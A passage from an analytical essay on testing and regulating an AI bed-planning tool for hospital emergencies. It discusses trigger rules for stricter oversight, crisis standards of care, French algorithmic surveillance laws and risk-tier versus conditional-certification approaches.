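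The outcomes are harder to interpret because a patient who never got an intensive-care bed has no intensive-care stay to compare with the prediction. If the hospital leaves these patients out, it tests the tool only on people doctors chose to admit, who may differ from those they turned away. Silent running also cannot show how doctors would have used the predictions.

Cases also accumulate slowly. If a hospital has four surges a year with 30 bed decisions in each, it will need two and a half years to collect 300 decisions. Several hospitals could collect them faster together, but their patients and procedures will differ. The hospital should also decide in advance whether anyone may look at the hidden predictions during a surge, because the test is no longer silent if a doctor can check them when in doubt.

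### Monitoring for untested conditions

After the earlier tests, the developer knows the range of conditions they covered and can build a monitor that compares current conditions with that range. For the bed tool, the monitor could track the number of free beds, patients per nurse, decisions per hour and the share of patients without blood results.

The monitoring system in the Toronto study worked best with large batches of patients, but a simple count can detect a large change sooner. Suppose blood results are normally missing for 10% of patients, but seven of the first ten patients from the crash have none. If the usual rate still held, the chance of seeing this would be less than one in 100,000. A monitor that counts missing results could therefore warn staff after ten patients, though it would need far more patients to detect a rise from 10% to 15%.

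A warning means that conditions are unfamiliar, but the predictions may still be right. Predictions can also be wrong without a warning, because the monitor compares only what the developer chose to measure. Staff have to report any change in how doctors use the predictions, since the software cannot detect it. Regulators could also use these signals as legal triggers, as the next section discusses.

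The developer also has to decide when old test results no longer apply. ESMA suggests that trading firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, replace a data feed or use an algorithm in a new market. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a significant change that nobody has tested. The same could happen to a bed tool whose developer updates it every month.

### A test plan for the bed-planning tool

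The developer and the hospital should agree on the tests and on what counts as a failure before they see any results. Otherwise they may be tempted to explain away a bad result. The numbers in the plan below are illustrative. Any failure in the last column would be a reason not to use the predictions to choose between patients.

| Step | Test | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| List conditions | Ask bed managers, nurses, laboratory staff and ambulance crews what a crash would change | Staff cannot agree on which decisions the predictions would inform |
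| Change the inputs | Delete blood results, delay them by two hours and swap two patients' readings | The tool gives a confident prediction without warning that key data are missing |
| Reweight records | Give severe cases half the total weight and report their results separately | The tool confuses long and short stays more often than doctors do |
| Simulate | Run 240 decisions in a day, with 60 in two hours and with two, five or ten free beds | The tool saves no more lives than a simple rule, or patients wait too long for a second doctor |
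| Hold an exercise | Give half the teams the tool, with some wrong predictions, for 60 casualties | Teams with the tool choose worse, or follow most of the wrong predictions |
| Run silently | Save hidden predictions and the arrival times of data in every surge for a year | Predictions or data often arrive after the doctor has had to decide |
| Monitor | Disconnect the laboratory feed during a drill | Staff get no warning within 15 minutes |

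The 240 decisions are twice the number expected on the day of the crash. The test uses the trading rule's safety margin but applies it to the disaster plan's estimate instead of the recent peak.

A provider may worry that these tests will look like preparation to sell the tool for triage, which could make it high-risk under the EU AI Act. The provider can make this less likely by stating clearly in all its materials that the tool is for planning beds and that the tests examine foreseeable misuse.

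Hospitals also need to know what the tests did not cover, in language that a doctor can read in a minute. If the tool passed every test, the statement might read:

> This tool predicts patients' length of stay to help plan beds. The developer has tested it with up to 240 simulated decisions a day, with blood results missing or two hours late, and in one exercise with 60 simulated casualties. The exercise produced no failures, but the true failure rate could be as high as 5%. The developer has not tested the tool on patients from a real mass-casualty incident, on children, or on patients with burns, blast injuries, or chemical or radiation exposure. It also has not tested the tool during a power cut, a cyberattack, or a shortage lasting more than three days. No test has shown that more patients survive a real disaster when doctors use these predictions to decide who gets a bed.

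## How can the triggering conditions be written without loopholes?

A rule that combines several triggers can close most of the loopholes that have caused trouble in practice, though no wording closes every loophole. Stricter duties should start automatically and end only when somebody decides to end them. Relaxed rules should start only when somebody outside the organisation allows them, and they should end automatically. That way, delay, confusion or silence leaves the stricter duties in place.

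### Three kinds of trigger

A trigger can be an official declaration, a measured threshold or a change in what people use the tool to decide. On the night of the train crash, the ambulance service might declare a major incident. The number of free intensive-care beds might fall below a set limit. Or a doctor might, for the first time, use a prediction to choose between two patients.

| Trigger | Delay | Manipulation | Dispute |
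|---|---|---|---|
| Official declaration | The official waits for certainty or fears the political cost | The official declares early to gain legal protection | Ward staff think the crisis began weeks before |
| Measured threshold | The number changes only after patients arrive | The hospital changes what it counts | People disagree about what a free bed is |
| Change of use | Nobody reports the new use until later | Staff call a ranking "background information" | Doctors disagree about whether a prediction influenced them |

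A declaration works for events nobody foresaw, because a person can recognise an emergency that is not on any list. A threshold is easier to check afterwards. A change of use is the trigger most closely tied to the cause of the danger, since most of the extra harm in the train-crash calculation came from the higher stakes of each decision. But it is the hardest to detect, because the bed tool receives the same data whatever people do with its predictions.

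The right trigger can also depend on the place. The Institute of Medicine gives the example of a paramedic who sees a tornado touch down. That sighting may be enough to activate the hospital's disaster plan in a small town, but in a large city officials first need to know how big the tornado was and where it landed.

People should write down any trigger before the emergency. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies set "if-then" triggers for AI in advance, so that certain incidents or signs of misuse automatically lead to independent review, closer human oversight or suspension. Xavier has not tested the proposal. AI-Compass' *Legal Compliance Framework for Crowd Safety AI* (2026) says that people, not the AI, should set the decision thresholds. The hospital's bed tool should therefore not determine when its own safeguards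 apply.

### Crisis standards of care in the pandemic

American hospitals had a trigger of this kind before COVID-19. Under the crisis standards of care described in the first section, a hospital moves from conventional to contingency to crisis capacity as its resources run short. *US Clinicians' Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* explains that at crisis capacity, a specialised triage team takes over allocating scarce resources so that bedside doctors don't have to ration them.

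Many written plans were vague about when this should happen. *Allocation of Scarce Resources in a Pandemic* (Romney, Fox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 31 state plans and found that only 16 had clear indicators, triggers and lines of responsibility.

ASPR TRACIE's *Crisis Standards of Care during COVID-19* (2022), a US government review, reports that nine state governments declared crisis standards. The other 41 states and the District of Columbia did not, although at least 39 of these 42 jurisdictions had crisis conditions at some point. In 15 states, hospitals apparently gave crisis care while the state neither declared it nor took any specific action, even though some of these states were running extra care sites because their hospitals were overwhelmed.

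Some declarations came too early. Many of the nine states made theirs at the start of the pandemic and included broad legal protections that, according to ASPR TRACIE, the situation may not have warranted. Elsewhere, officials found it hard to decide when to declare because hospitals kept moving between contingency and crisis. Anecdotal evidence suggests that political and practical pressures also influenced their decisions.

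Hospitals sometimes had to act before the state did. *Management of the Clinical and Academic Mission in an Urban Otolaryngology Department* reports that Rush University Medical Center in Chicago reorganised its command structure six weeks before the Illinois health department notified the state's emergency operations centre, on 16 April 2020, that hospitals might need crisis standards. The early move was good preparation, but a safeguard tied to the state's notice would not have applied during those six weeks.

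Doctors also rationed care without any declaration. For *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023), Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors, between December 2020 and December 2021. Several believed they had worked in a crisis long before it was declared, or without it ever being declared. One doctor in Idaho said that the intensive-care specialists wanted a statewide declaration, but their hospitals' administrators did not think conditions were bad enough. A doctor in Minnesota had two patients waiting for long-term acute care. When a place opened, the doctor gave it, without "a ton of thought", to the patient of about 50 instead of the 80-year-old.

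A declaration did not necessarily change much either. Another Idaho doctor told Butler and colleagues that the hospital never activated its triage committee, and that beds went to whoever came first or whoever phoned first when one came free. The researchers interviewed 23 people, many of whom they found through colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common this was, only that a declaration can leave bedside decisions unchanged.

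If a state declaration had been the only trigger for stricter checks on the bed tool, those checks would never have started in at least 39 jurisdictions that had crisis conditions. The Minnesota doctor could have consulted a prediction of how long each patient would stay without any extra safeguard.

A rule for an AI tool should list the duties that begin when its trigger occurs as carefully as it defines the trigger, because the name of an emergency level does not determine those duties. *Triage Procedures for Critical Care Resource Allocation During Scarcity* (Ennis, Riggan and colleagues, 2023) compared 32 state procedures for deciding who gets critical care in a shortage. In Oklahoma, heart failure that only slightly limits everyday activity (class II on a standard scale) lowered a patient's priority. In neighbouring New Mexico, only the most severe class, IV, did so. A "crisis" could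 therefore lower the same patient's priority in one state but not the other.

### How the electricity grid measures an emergency

Europe's electricity rules rely mainly on measurements. Article 18 of Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485, which covers the operation of high-voltage grids, sets out when a grid is in a normal, alert, emergency or blackout state, or is recovering from a blackout. The grid operator determines the state in real time.

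| State | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Normal | Voltage, power flows and frequency are within limits, and would stay there after any failure on the operator's list |
| Alert | Voltage and power flows are within limits, but a listed failure would break the limits, reserves have been down by more than 20% for over 30 minutes, or frequency has drifted for too long |
| Emergency | Voltage, power flows or frequency are outside their limits, the operator has activated part of its defence plan, or essential control tools have been unavailable for over 30 minutes |

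The frequency conditions specify both how large a deviation must be and how long it must last. The grid in continental Europe, which runs at 50 hertz, enters the alert state if the frequency is off by more than 0.1 hertz for over five minutes, or by more than 0.05 hertz for over 15 minutes. A small deviation can therefore change the state if it lasts long enough, but a brief fluctuation does not.

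Three of these ideas would suit a hospital. The alert state depends on what one more failure would do, so a hospital could ask whether it would still have enough beds if the next ambulance brought two critically ill patients. The grid is also in the emergency state when its operator uses emergency measures, and a hospital that opens beds in a corridor could likewise hardly claim to be running normally. Finally, an operator that loses its control tools for more than half an hour must treat the grid as being in an emergency, even if the grid is fine. A hospital that no longer knows how many beds it has should do the same and treat its situation as an emergency.

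The comparison has limits, because grid measurements are harder to manipulate than bed counts. Frequency is nearly the same across the connected grid, so an operator in a neighbouring country can check it. Only the hospital can count its own free beds, and its count may not reflect the care it can provide. One Californian clinician told Butler and colleagues that managers had created new intensive-care capacity without consulting frontline staff enough. The official count would still have included one room where, according to the clinician, staff would not have been able to see the monitors.

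### How France's surveillance permission grew

A permission can widen over time even if its trigger is clear at the start. In May 2023, ahead of the Paris Olympics, France authorised algorithmic video surveillance as an experiment. The software analyses live camera images for predetermined events, such as an abandoned bag, and alerts security staff. The law allowed its use only for sports, recreational or cultural events whose attendance or circumstances left them particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), France's constitutional court, upheld the measure with several reservations about how to interpret it.

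The trigger always covered events other than the Olympics. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), by a digital rights group that opposes the technology, reports that the authorities found sufficient risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. A large concert can be a terrorist target, so these uses were not obviously abuses, but they show how much discretion a phrase like "particularly exposed" gives the official who applies it.

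An official evaluation committee criticised the software's effectiveness and usefulness, according to La Quadrature du Net. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, concluded that the results were too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to continue the experiment.

| Step | Result | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Law on the 2024 Games (May 2023) | Experiment authorised for events | 31 March 2025 |
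| Transport-security bill (April 2025) | Constitutional court rejected the extension | No change |
| Law on the 2030 Winter Games | Experiment revived | 31 December 2027 |
| RIPOST security law (summer 2026) | Experiment extended and widened | 31 December 2030 |

The court rejected the 2025 extension because it had no link with the original transport bill, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains in a submission to the court. The permission then lapsed for at least eight months, since the bill that revived it was still in committee in December 2025. The expiry date therefore ended the permission for a time, but parliament could restore it with a new law.

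That bill cited the 2030 Winter Games as the reason for an extension that would end before the Games began. A speaker in committee at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, pointed out the mismatch but defended the shorter period, arguing that an experiment should not go on forever. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) proposed an end date a year earlier, and *Amendement N° CL44*, from the same group, would have limited the permission to 1–17 February 2030, around the Games. The committee rejected both.

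The 2026 law extended coverage beyond events to buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to the same risks, either permanently or because of exceptional circumstances. The interior minister decides which places are on the list. Parliament adopted the law on 21 July, according to RTL's *Rodéos, protoxyde d'azote, amende pour consommation de stupéfiants... Le Parlement adopte définitivement* (2026), and the constitutional court upheld most of it on 14 August, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026) reports.

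The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026), which the government proposed and deputies adopted in July, set a different duration for each case. An authorisation for an event would last a month and one for exceptional circumstances up to three months, both renewable. For a place at permanent risk, it would last as long as the authorisation for the cameras. The authorities would have to suspend it as soon as its conditions no longer applied, but that duty would have little effect where the risk is permanent by definition.

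The government argued that testing the software in more varied and more frequent situations would produce better evidence, which is a fair answer to an evaluation that found too little data. But if weak results lead to a longer and wider experiment, the expiry date gives nobody much reason to show that the software works. The experiment was due to last 22 months and can now run for more than seven and a half years. As of September 2026, the list of places was still unknown, and La Quadrature du Net did not know whether the evaluation committee would continue.

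### Five loopholes and how to close them

The organisation using the AI system may declare its own emergency. Many American state plans let hospitals do this, and in 11 states a hospital or hospital association declared crisis standards without state action. This is most dangerous when the declaration relaxes a rule, because the organisation that benefits also decides whether the declaration is necessary. A hospital should be able to impose stricter duties on itself at any time, but an outside body should have to approve any relaxation. ASPR TRACIE recommends making all crisis declarations statewide, since a hospital that declares alone takes on legal risk without necessarily improving care. That makes sense for legal protection and for sharing patients between hospitals, but a single hospital should not need the state's permission to check its software more carefully.

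The opposite problem is that nobody declares an emergency, as happened in most states during the pandemic. A declaration may bring bad publicity, lawsuits or extra work, so each official has a reason to wait for another to act. If the stricter duties start automatically at a set threshold, no official has to act first. A change in how the system is used should also start them, in case doctors are already rationing beds while the official count looks normal.

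Temporary permissions can stay in force after the reason for them has passed, as happened with the French experiment and the American authorisations that outlasted the COVID-19 emergency. An expiry date helps only if renewing the permission is harder than letting it lapse. Whoever renews it should therefore have to give new evidence, and after one or two renewals someone else should make the decision. For an experiment, the law should state beforehand which results would end it. If the evaluation is inconclusive, the permission should lapse unless its supporters can explain what a further test would measure and how long it would take.

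A hospital can also keep its numbers just above the limit that triggers stricter duties. If the limit is two free beds, managers can open two makeshift beds and report four. They can also leave patients in the emergency department so that the intensive-care unit appears to have room. A better definition of a free bed would partly fix this. *Clinical Guidelines for Diagnosis and Treatment of Botulism, 2021* (2021) treats a hospital's capacity as a combination of space, staff, supplies and equipment, so a bed without a nurse should not count as free. The count should also subtract patients who are waiting for a bed.

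Definitions do not stop deliberate evasion, so outside reviewers should look for suspicious patterns. For example, they should ask for an explanation if a hospital reported three free beds on 20 days in a month and never reported two. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime. The EU AI Act also penalizes providers that misclassify a system to avoid the Act's duties.

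Finally, officials may use a declaration made for one purpose to justify another. France's law limits the surveillance to preventing terrorism and serious threats to safety, and that limit has held better than the limits on place and time. The Assemblée nationale adopted a separate bill that would allow similar software to detect theft in shops, but it has stalled. Negotiators from the two houses also removed a similar measure from the 2026 security law. But a bill to extend algorithmic surveillance to general use went to a Senate committee in May 2026 (Assemblée nationale, 2026).

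To prevent this, each declaration should name the tool, the decision it may inform, the place and the incident. Any other use would need a new declaration. For example, permission to use the bed tool's predictions after a train crash should not let the hospital use them a week later to decide whose planned operation to cancel.

### A clause for the bed-planning tool

The clause below applies these remedies to a hospital with about 50 intensive-care beds. A regulator could make it a condition of using the tool. The numbers are illustrative.

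> 1. **Surge duties.** A doctor choosing between patients must record a choice before looking at the tool's predictions. If the predictions change that choice, a second doctor must confirm the change. If no second doctor answers within ten minutes, the first choice stands.
> 2. **Start.** Surge duties start automatically when (a) the hospital has had two or fewer spare beds for 30 minutes, (b) the ambulance service declares a major incident and names the hospital as a destination, or (c) anyone uses a prediction to choose between patients. The duty medical director, whom the rota must name for every shift, may also start them at any time.
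> 3. **Spare beds.** The number of spare beds is the number of free, equipped intensive-care beds that have a nurse available, minus the number of patients in the hospital waiting for one.
> 4. **End.** The duty medical director may end surge duties if the hospital has had at least five spare beds for the past 12 hours, the ambulance service has closed the incident, and nobody is using predictions to choose between patients.
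> 5. **Relaxation.** Only the regional health authority's duty officer may suspend the second doctor's check. The suspension covers only one named incident. It expires after 12 hours or when surge duties end, whichever is sooner. The officer may renew it once.
> 6. **Doubt.** If the bed count is more than 30 minutes old, or staff disagree about whether surge duties apply, the duties apply.
> 7. **Log and review.** The hospital must log bed counts, starts, ends, suspensions, recorded choices and any changes to them. Reviewers from outside the hospital must examine the log within 30 days of each surge, and every 30 days during a long one. Once a year, they must also check for periods when the count stayed just above two.

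The second doctor confirms only the choices that the predictions change. This limits the number of checks and makes the first doctor think before seeing the tool's answer. The relaxation expires automatically but the surge duties do not, because losing a safeguard during a crisis would leave patients with less protection when they most needed it.

A hospital that voluntarily adopted the clause might create evidence that it had given the tool a new, high-risk purpose under the EU AI Act. If a regulator imposed the clause instead, it would need to say how the clause affects the tool's classification.

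### A sudden crash

Suppose that the trains collide at 17:40, when the hospital has eight spare beds.

| Time | Event | Spare beds |
|---|---|---|
| 17:55 | The ambulance service declares a major incident and names the hospital | 8 |
| 18:20 | The first passengers arrive | 7 |
| 19:10 | The count reaches the limit | 2 |
| 19:40 | The count has been at or below the limit for 30 minutes | −4 |

The declaration starts surge duties 25 minutes before the first passenger arrives. The bed count alone would not have started them until 19:40, when the hospital had four more patients waiting than beds. If doctors make 60 decisions in the first two hours, about 40 would have come before the duties began under the bed count alone.

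The clause also reduces the backlog of checks. In the earlier simulation, a second doctor who had to confirm all 60 decisions had 36 left after two hours. If the predictions change one choice in five, the doctor has only 12 to confirm, which takes an hour at five minutes each.

The clause fails if the ambulance service names a different hospital and injured passengers arrive by taxi. Surge duties would then depend on the bed count or on a doctor's use of a prediction. The trigger for a change of use also comes one decision too late, because the first doctor to use a prediction has already seen it. Even after the declaration, a doctor who saw the predictions at a morning meeting cannot make a fully independent choice that evening. If all the second doctors are in surgery, the predictions go unused, which helps patients only if the doctors choose better without them.

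### A slow winter surge

In an influenza season, the number of spare beds might be 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4, 5 and 6 on ten successive days. With a single limit of two beds, surge duties would start and stop three times within a week, and staff would struggle to remember which rules applied each day. With separate limits for starting and ending, the duties would start on the third day and continue until the ninth.

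The clause works less well if the count stays at three for six weeks, never falling to two, and no ambulance service declares a major incident. Unless the medical director steps in, only a change of use can then start the duties, and that change may be gradual. For example, the bed manager mentions at a meeting how long a patient is predicted to stay, a doctor remembers it, and a few days later the prediction influences who gets a bed. Like the doctor in Minnesota who chose between two patients without much thought, they may not notice that they have made a decision the clause covers. The yearly review might spot the six weeks at three, but only after the patients have left.

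During a long surge, the hospital might never have five spare beds for 12 hours, and the duties could last until spring. Tired doctors might start to look at the prediction before recording their own choice. The software could prevent some of this by hiding each prediction until the doctor has entered a choice, but it could not stop a doctor from asking a colleague who had already seen it. The hospital might also ask the health authority to suspend the second doctor's check. A suspension could last only 24 hours per incident, but the clause does not define "incident", so an official under pressure could describe each bad week as a new one.

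### A false alarm

Suppose the ambulance service declares a major incident at 14:00 after a report of a derailed passenger train. The train turns out to be empty, and the service closes the incident at 14:40. The hospital has had at least eight spare beds since the previous day, so the medical director can end surge duties at once. If the health authority had suspended the second doctor's check in the meantime, that suspension would end too.

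Forty minutes of extra care with a few bed decisions is a small burden. In the train-crash calculation, restoring the staff's usual ability to catch errors would prevent 0.48 serious harms. If each false alarm caused 0.01 serious harms by taking doctors away from other patients, the hospital could accept up to 48 false alarms for every real crash. The clause would not fully restore that ability, so the true limit would be lower, but the case for a trigger that is easy to set off is still strong.

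Frequent false alarms could still weaken the clause, because staff who have repeatedly followed the procedure for nothing may start to skip it. A faulty data feed could be worse than a mistaken declaration because it would recur. If the bed count stopped updating every night, surge duties would apply every night, and managers would soon want to drop the rule about doubt. The hospital would do better to repair the feed or have a nurse count the beds by hand.

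## Should a system's risk level switch, or stay fixed at its worst case?

The risk level should stay fixed for some duties and switch for others. Testing and certification have to match the worst conditions in which people are likely to use a system, because nobody can complete them once an emergency has started. Staffing, logging and limits on what the system may decide can change within minutes, so there is little reason to keep them at their strictest when the risk is low. A single risk level for both kinds of duty will probably be too strict for one or too lenient for the other.

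### The case for a fixed tier

When a system's risk tier is fixed at its worst case, the duties apply without anyone having to declare an emergency, count beds or notice that a doctor has started to use a prediction differently. Most American states never declared crisis standards during the pandemic even though their hospitals were in crisis. Duties that applied all year would have covered those hospitals.

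The usual objection, that emergencies are too rare to justify strict duties all year, is stronger for a hospital than for a provider. If each hospital has an emergency as bad as the train crash once in ten years, a provider that sells its bed tool to 1,000 hospitals will have customers in about 100 such emergencies a year, or roughly two a week.

The stronger objection is cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing the tool for crisis use costs €600,000. Spread over 60 hospitals and five years, that is €2,000 per hospital per year. With only three hospitals, it is €40,000, and the provider may withdraw the tool. Doctors might then paste patients' notes into a chatbot that nobody has tested for the task.

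In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) propose a strict rule of this kind for AI agents, systems that plan and act with some independence. An organisation scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve features, such as whether people can undo its actions and how sensitive its data are. A single 3 puts the agent in the top tier. In one example, a decision-support agent averages only 1.42 but lands in the top tier because it may handle regulated data.

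Liu and colleagues recognise that this could discourage useful tools, and mention speech software that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that an early warning gives developers time to build safeguards, and that low-risk features should never offset a high-risk one.

The paper's own examples show two weaknesses. First, four of the seven types of agent end up in the top tier and none in the bottom one, so the tiers do little to separate them. Second, the bed tool uses patient records, so it would probably be in the top tier too, and it would stay there whether or not any trains collided, because none of the twelve features measures time pressure or a shortage of beds.

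The rule also lets one subjective score decide the tier. Under the scoring guide, an agent with full authority to execute transactions should get a 3, but the example agent that makes purchases and payments gets a 1 on that feature and lands in the middle tier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may score the same system differently, and advise them to repeat the assessment when the deployment context changes.

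### How the car industry rates hazards

A worst-case rule also has to specify how bad a case to consider, because there could always be a worse night, with two crashes, a power cut and an influenza epidemic. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 deals with this by giving less weight to rare situations.

The standard covers malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Engineers consider what each malfunction would do in different driving situations, and give each combination three ratings:

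- **Severity** runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- **Exposure** runs from E0 (practically never) to E4 (a situation that arises on almost every drive).
- **Controllability** runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm).

Together, the ratings determine how rigorously the manufacturer must design and test the part. The levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. If any rating is 0, no level applies. Otherwise, the levels in the official table correspond to the sum of the three ratings, with 7 for A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D. If the sum is 6 or less, ordinary quality control is enough.

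Suppose both headlights fail. These ratings are illustrative:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlit country road at night | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | B |
| Lit city street at night | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | None |

The design has to meet the most demanding rating. The manufacturer has to build the headlights to level B, even for a customer who rarely leaves the city, and the level stays the same on every road.

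The standard does not apply to hospitals, but its method gives an interesting result for the bed tool. On an ordinary day, a wrong prediction normally injures nobody (S0), so no level applies. When beds run out, a mistake may kill (S3), and in the train-crash calculation the staff catch only 40% of errors (C3). The level then depends on how often beds run out:

| How often beds run out | Exposure | Level |
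|---|---|---|
| Less than once a year | 1 | A |
| A few times a year | 2 | B |
| Every month | 3 | C |
| Almost every day | 4 | D |

A hospital that often runs short would therefore need a more rigorously tested tool than one that rarely does. A provider selling to both would have to meet the higher level or restrict its sales.

Giving rare situations less weight makes most sense when a fault is no more likely in a dangerous situation than in a safe one. For example, a headlight doesn't fail because the road is dark. But a disaster can cause a medical tool's errors, through missing blood results and unfamiliar patients, so giving disasters less weight because they are rare could understate the danger. The tool can also be wrong without malfunctioning. For cars, a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers that kind of hazard and requires developers to look for the conditions that cause it.

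### Which duties can switch?

The argument for switching is that effort should go where it prevents the most harm. Suppose a second doctor takes five minutes to check each decision in the train-crash example and halves the share of errors that nobody catches:

| | Ordinary day | Crash day |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 40 | 120 |
| Doctor's time | 3.3 hours | 10 hours |
| Serious harms prevented | 0.0004 | 0.36 |
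| Hours per serious harm prevented | About 8,300 | About 28 |

An hour of checking prevents 300 times as much harm on the crash day as on an ordinary day. Requiring the check every day would take more than 1,200 hours of doctors' time a year at each hospital, leaving less time for other patients. Testing is different because the provider pays for it once and every hospital benefits.

This is a good reason to switch the check on and off, but it doesn't apply to duties that take months, such as certification by an outside body, which has to begin before the ambulances arrive.

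| Duty | How long it takes | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on severe cases | Months | Suitable patient records |
| Obtain certification | Months | Test results and documentation |
| Train staff | Days or weeks | A written procedure |
| Add a second doctor | Minutes | A doctor on the rota who is free to help |
| Log every choice | Seconds | Software with a logging function |
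| Hide the predictions | Seconds | Software that can hide them |

The first two duties apply before the system goes on the market, and the last three apply while it is in use. Training falls between them, since a hospital can repeat it during the tool's life but not in the middle of a crisis. Even the fastest duties depend on earlier preparation. A hospital can turn on logging at 19:00 only if the provider built that function before sale.

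Duties that apply during use cannot make up for missing tests either. A second doctor may question an odd prediction, but cannot know how often the tool is wrong about crush injuries if nobody has measured its error rate on them. If the provider tested the tool only for planning, the safest change on the night of the crash is probably to stop using it to choose between patients.

People disagree about whether switching makes staff more careful or less. A doctor who has confirmed 40 unimportant predictions every day for years may confirm the fatal one without reading it, but one who performs the check once in ten years may not remember how. The German guideline review found that ambulance staff became less accurate at triage within a year or so of training, which supports the second worry. Regular drills would address it with far less work than a daily check.

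### Certificates with conditions attached

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are meant to get the slow work of certification done early and automate the quick safety check during use. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp developed them at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany for machines that connect to each other in use, such as a tractor and a baler from different manufacturers. Because nobody can certify every possible pair in advance, each manufacturer obtains a certificate stating what its machine guarantees under certain conditions. The machines check those conditions when a farmer connects them.

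A certificate for the bed tool might offer two guarantees:

| The provider guarantees that the tool is accurate enough to... | If all these conditions hold |
|---|---|
| Help choose between patients | At least 90% of patients have blood results, the bed count is less than 30 minutes old, and a second doctor is available |
| Plan tomorrow's beds | Staff have updated the records in the past 24 hours |

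If the laboratory feed fails at 19:00 on the night of the crash and the share of patients with blood results falls to 60%, the first guarantee lapses and the screen changes to "for planning only". The guarantee resumes when the results return. No certifier has to act that night, because the provider has already shown that the tool is accurate enough when the conditions hold.

The provider still has to test the first guarantee to the standard a crash requires. If it cannot afford to, it can offer the second guarantee alone, and the hospital will know before any disaster that it has only a planning tool. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a system's risk tier stays the same when its stated conditions of use no longer hold.

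Conditional certificates work only for conditions that software can measure. The bed tool can count blood results, but it cannot detect that patients' injuries are unlike any in its training data unless somebody has recorded those injuries. The guarantee is also most likely to lapse in a disaster, when doctors most want help.

### Would a score work better than a tier?

A score could rise gradually as conditions worsened, without a sudden jump between tiers. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose one for 29 kinds of AI failure. They first rate a failure's likelihood and impact from 0 to 5 and convert the product into a severity between 0 and 1:

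Severity = 1 − e^(−3 × likelihood × impact ÷ 25)

They then add five contextual factors, each also between 0 and 1. With the default weights, the formula is:

Score = 0.35 × severity + 0.15 × social sensitivity + 0.15 × regulatory level + 0.10 × technical exposure + 0.10 × deployment environment + 0.15 × risk left after safeguards

The context in which a system is used can change a failure's risk tier. Scores count as moderate from 0.50, high from 0.70 and critical from 0.85. The failure "deployment drift", which includes distribution shift after release, has a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 3, so its severity is 0.513. Its score is 0.617 (moderate) for a general-purpose chatbot, but would be 0.742 (high) for a diagnostic assistant in healthcare with the default factors.

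The train crash has less effect. If a hospital raised social sensitivity, deployment environment and remaining risk to their maximum of 1, the score would reach only 0.802, which is still rated high. Also raising the impact from 3 to 5 would bring the score to 0.867, which is rated critical. The score would then be 17% higher than before the crash, while expected harm in the earlier calculation rose 900-fold.

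Adding the factors causes this, because each factor's weight limits its effect. The deployment environment can never contribute more than 0.10, however dangerous it is. Adding also gives the chatbot a score of 0.438 for a failure with zero likelihood, because the contextual factors still count. Multiplying the factors would solve both problems, but errors would compound. If four factors were each twice as high as they should be, the result would be 16 times what it should be.

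The numbers are only partly based on data. The likelihoods come from the public AI Incident Database. Muhammad and colleagues say they sorted its more than 1,200 incidents by hand into the 29 groups, but the counts they give for the groups add up to only 624. Counts of reported incidents are also a poor guide to probability, because nobody knows how often people used similar systems without trouble. Excessive trust caused by a system's interface accounts for two incidents and is given a likelihood of zero, but cases like a tired doctor accepting a bad ranking may never appear in such a database.

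The other inputs depend more on judgement. Several contextual values follow legal categories, so a high-risk use under the EU AI Act gets a social sensitivity of at least 0.85 and a minimal-risk use gets at most 0.70. A bed planner outside the high-risk list could get a low value even on the crash day. If a regulator used the score to set the legal tier, the reasoning would be circular, because the score already depends partly on the tier.

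Muhammad and colleagues let organisations choose their own weights, using expert judgement or other methods. They also varied the inputs at random to test how much the scores changed. The highest score, 0.770 for discriminatory outcomes, rose only to 0.783 at the 90th percentile. But they assumed the inputs were nearly right. For example, they varied social sensitivity around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The simulation therefore shows that small errors in the inputs make little difference to the scores, but it does not show that systems with higher scores do more harm.

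A hospital could still use such a score to decide which weaknesses to fix first. The score would be a weak basis for a legal duty, because a provider could dispute every weight.

### Should regulators give up on tiers?

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that better categories will not solve the problem. Organisations constantly reconfigure, repurpose and combine AI systems, so a model that is low-risk alone may become dangerous as part of a larger decision process. Companies also respond to the categories, and may split a system into parts, rename it or pass the risk to their customers, which moves the harm to where regulators watch less closely.

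The bed planner fits this description well. Paz would have regulators map who is involved, what incentives they have and how their decisions affect each other. Regulators would also simulate a rule before adopting it and revise it as people adapted.

The main reply is that a duty needs a boundary. At 19:10 on the night of the crash, the medical director has to know whether a second doctor must sign, and a map of incentives cannot settle that. A court deciding whether the hospital broke the law needs a boundary too. Companies could also design around any boundary drawn from the map. Paz argues mainly from complex systems theory, which can explain why companies might evade tiers but not how often they do.

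Paz does not reject risk assessment altogether, and the two approaches are easier to combine than the criticism suggests. A regulator could use simulations to find where a boundary would fail and still set one in writing.

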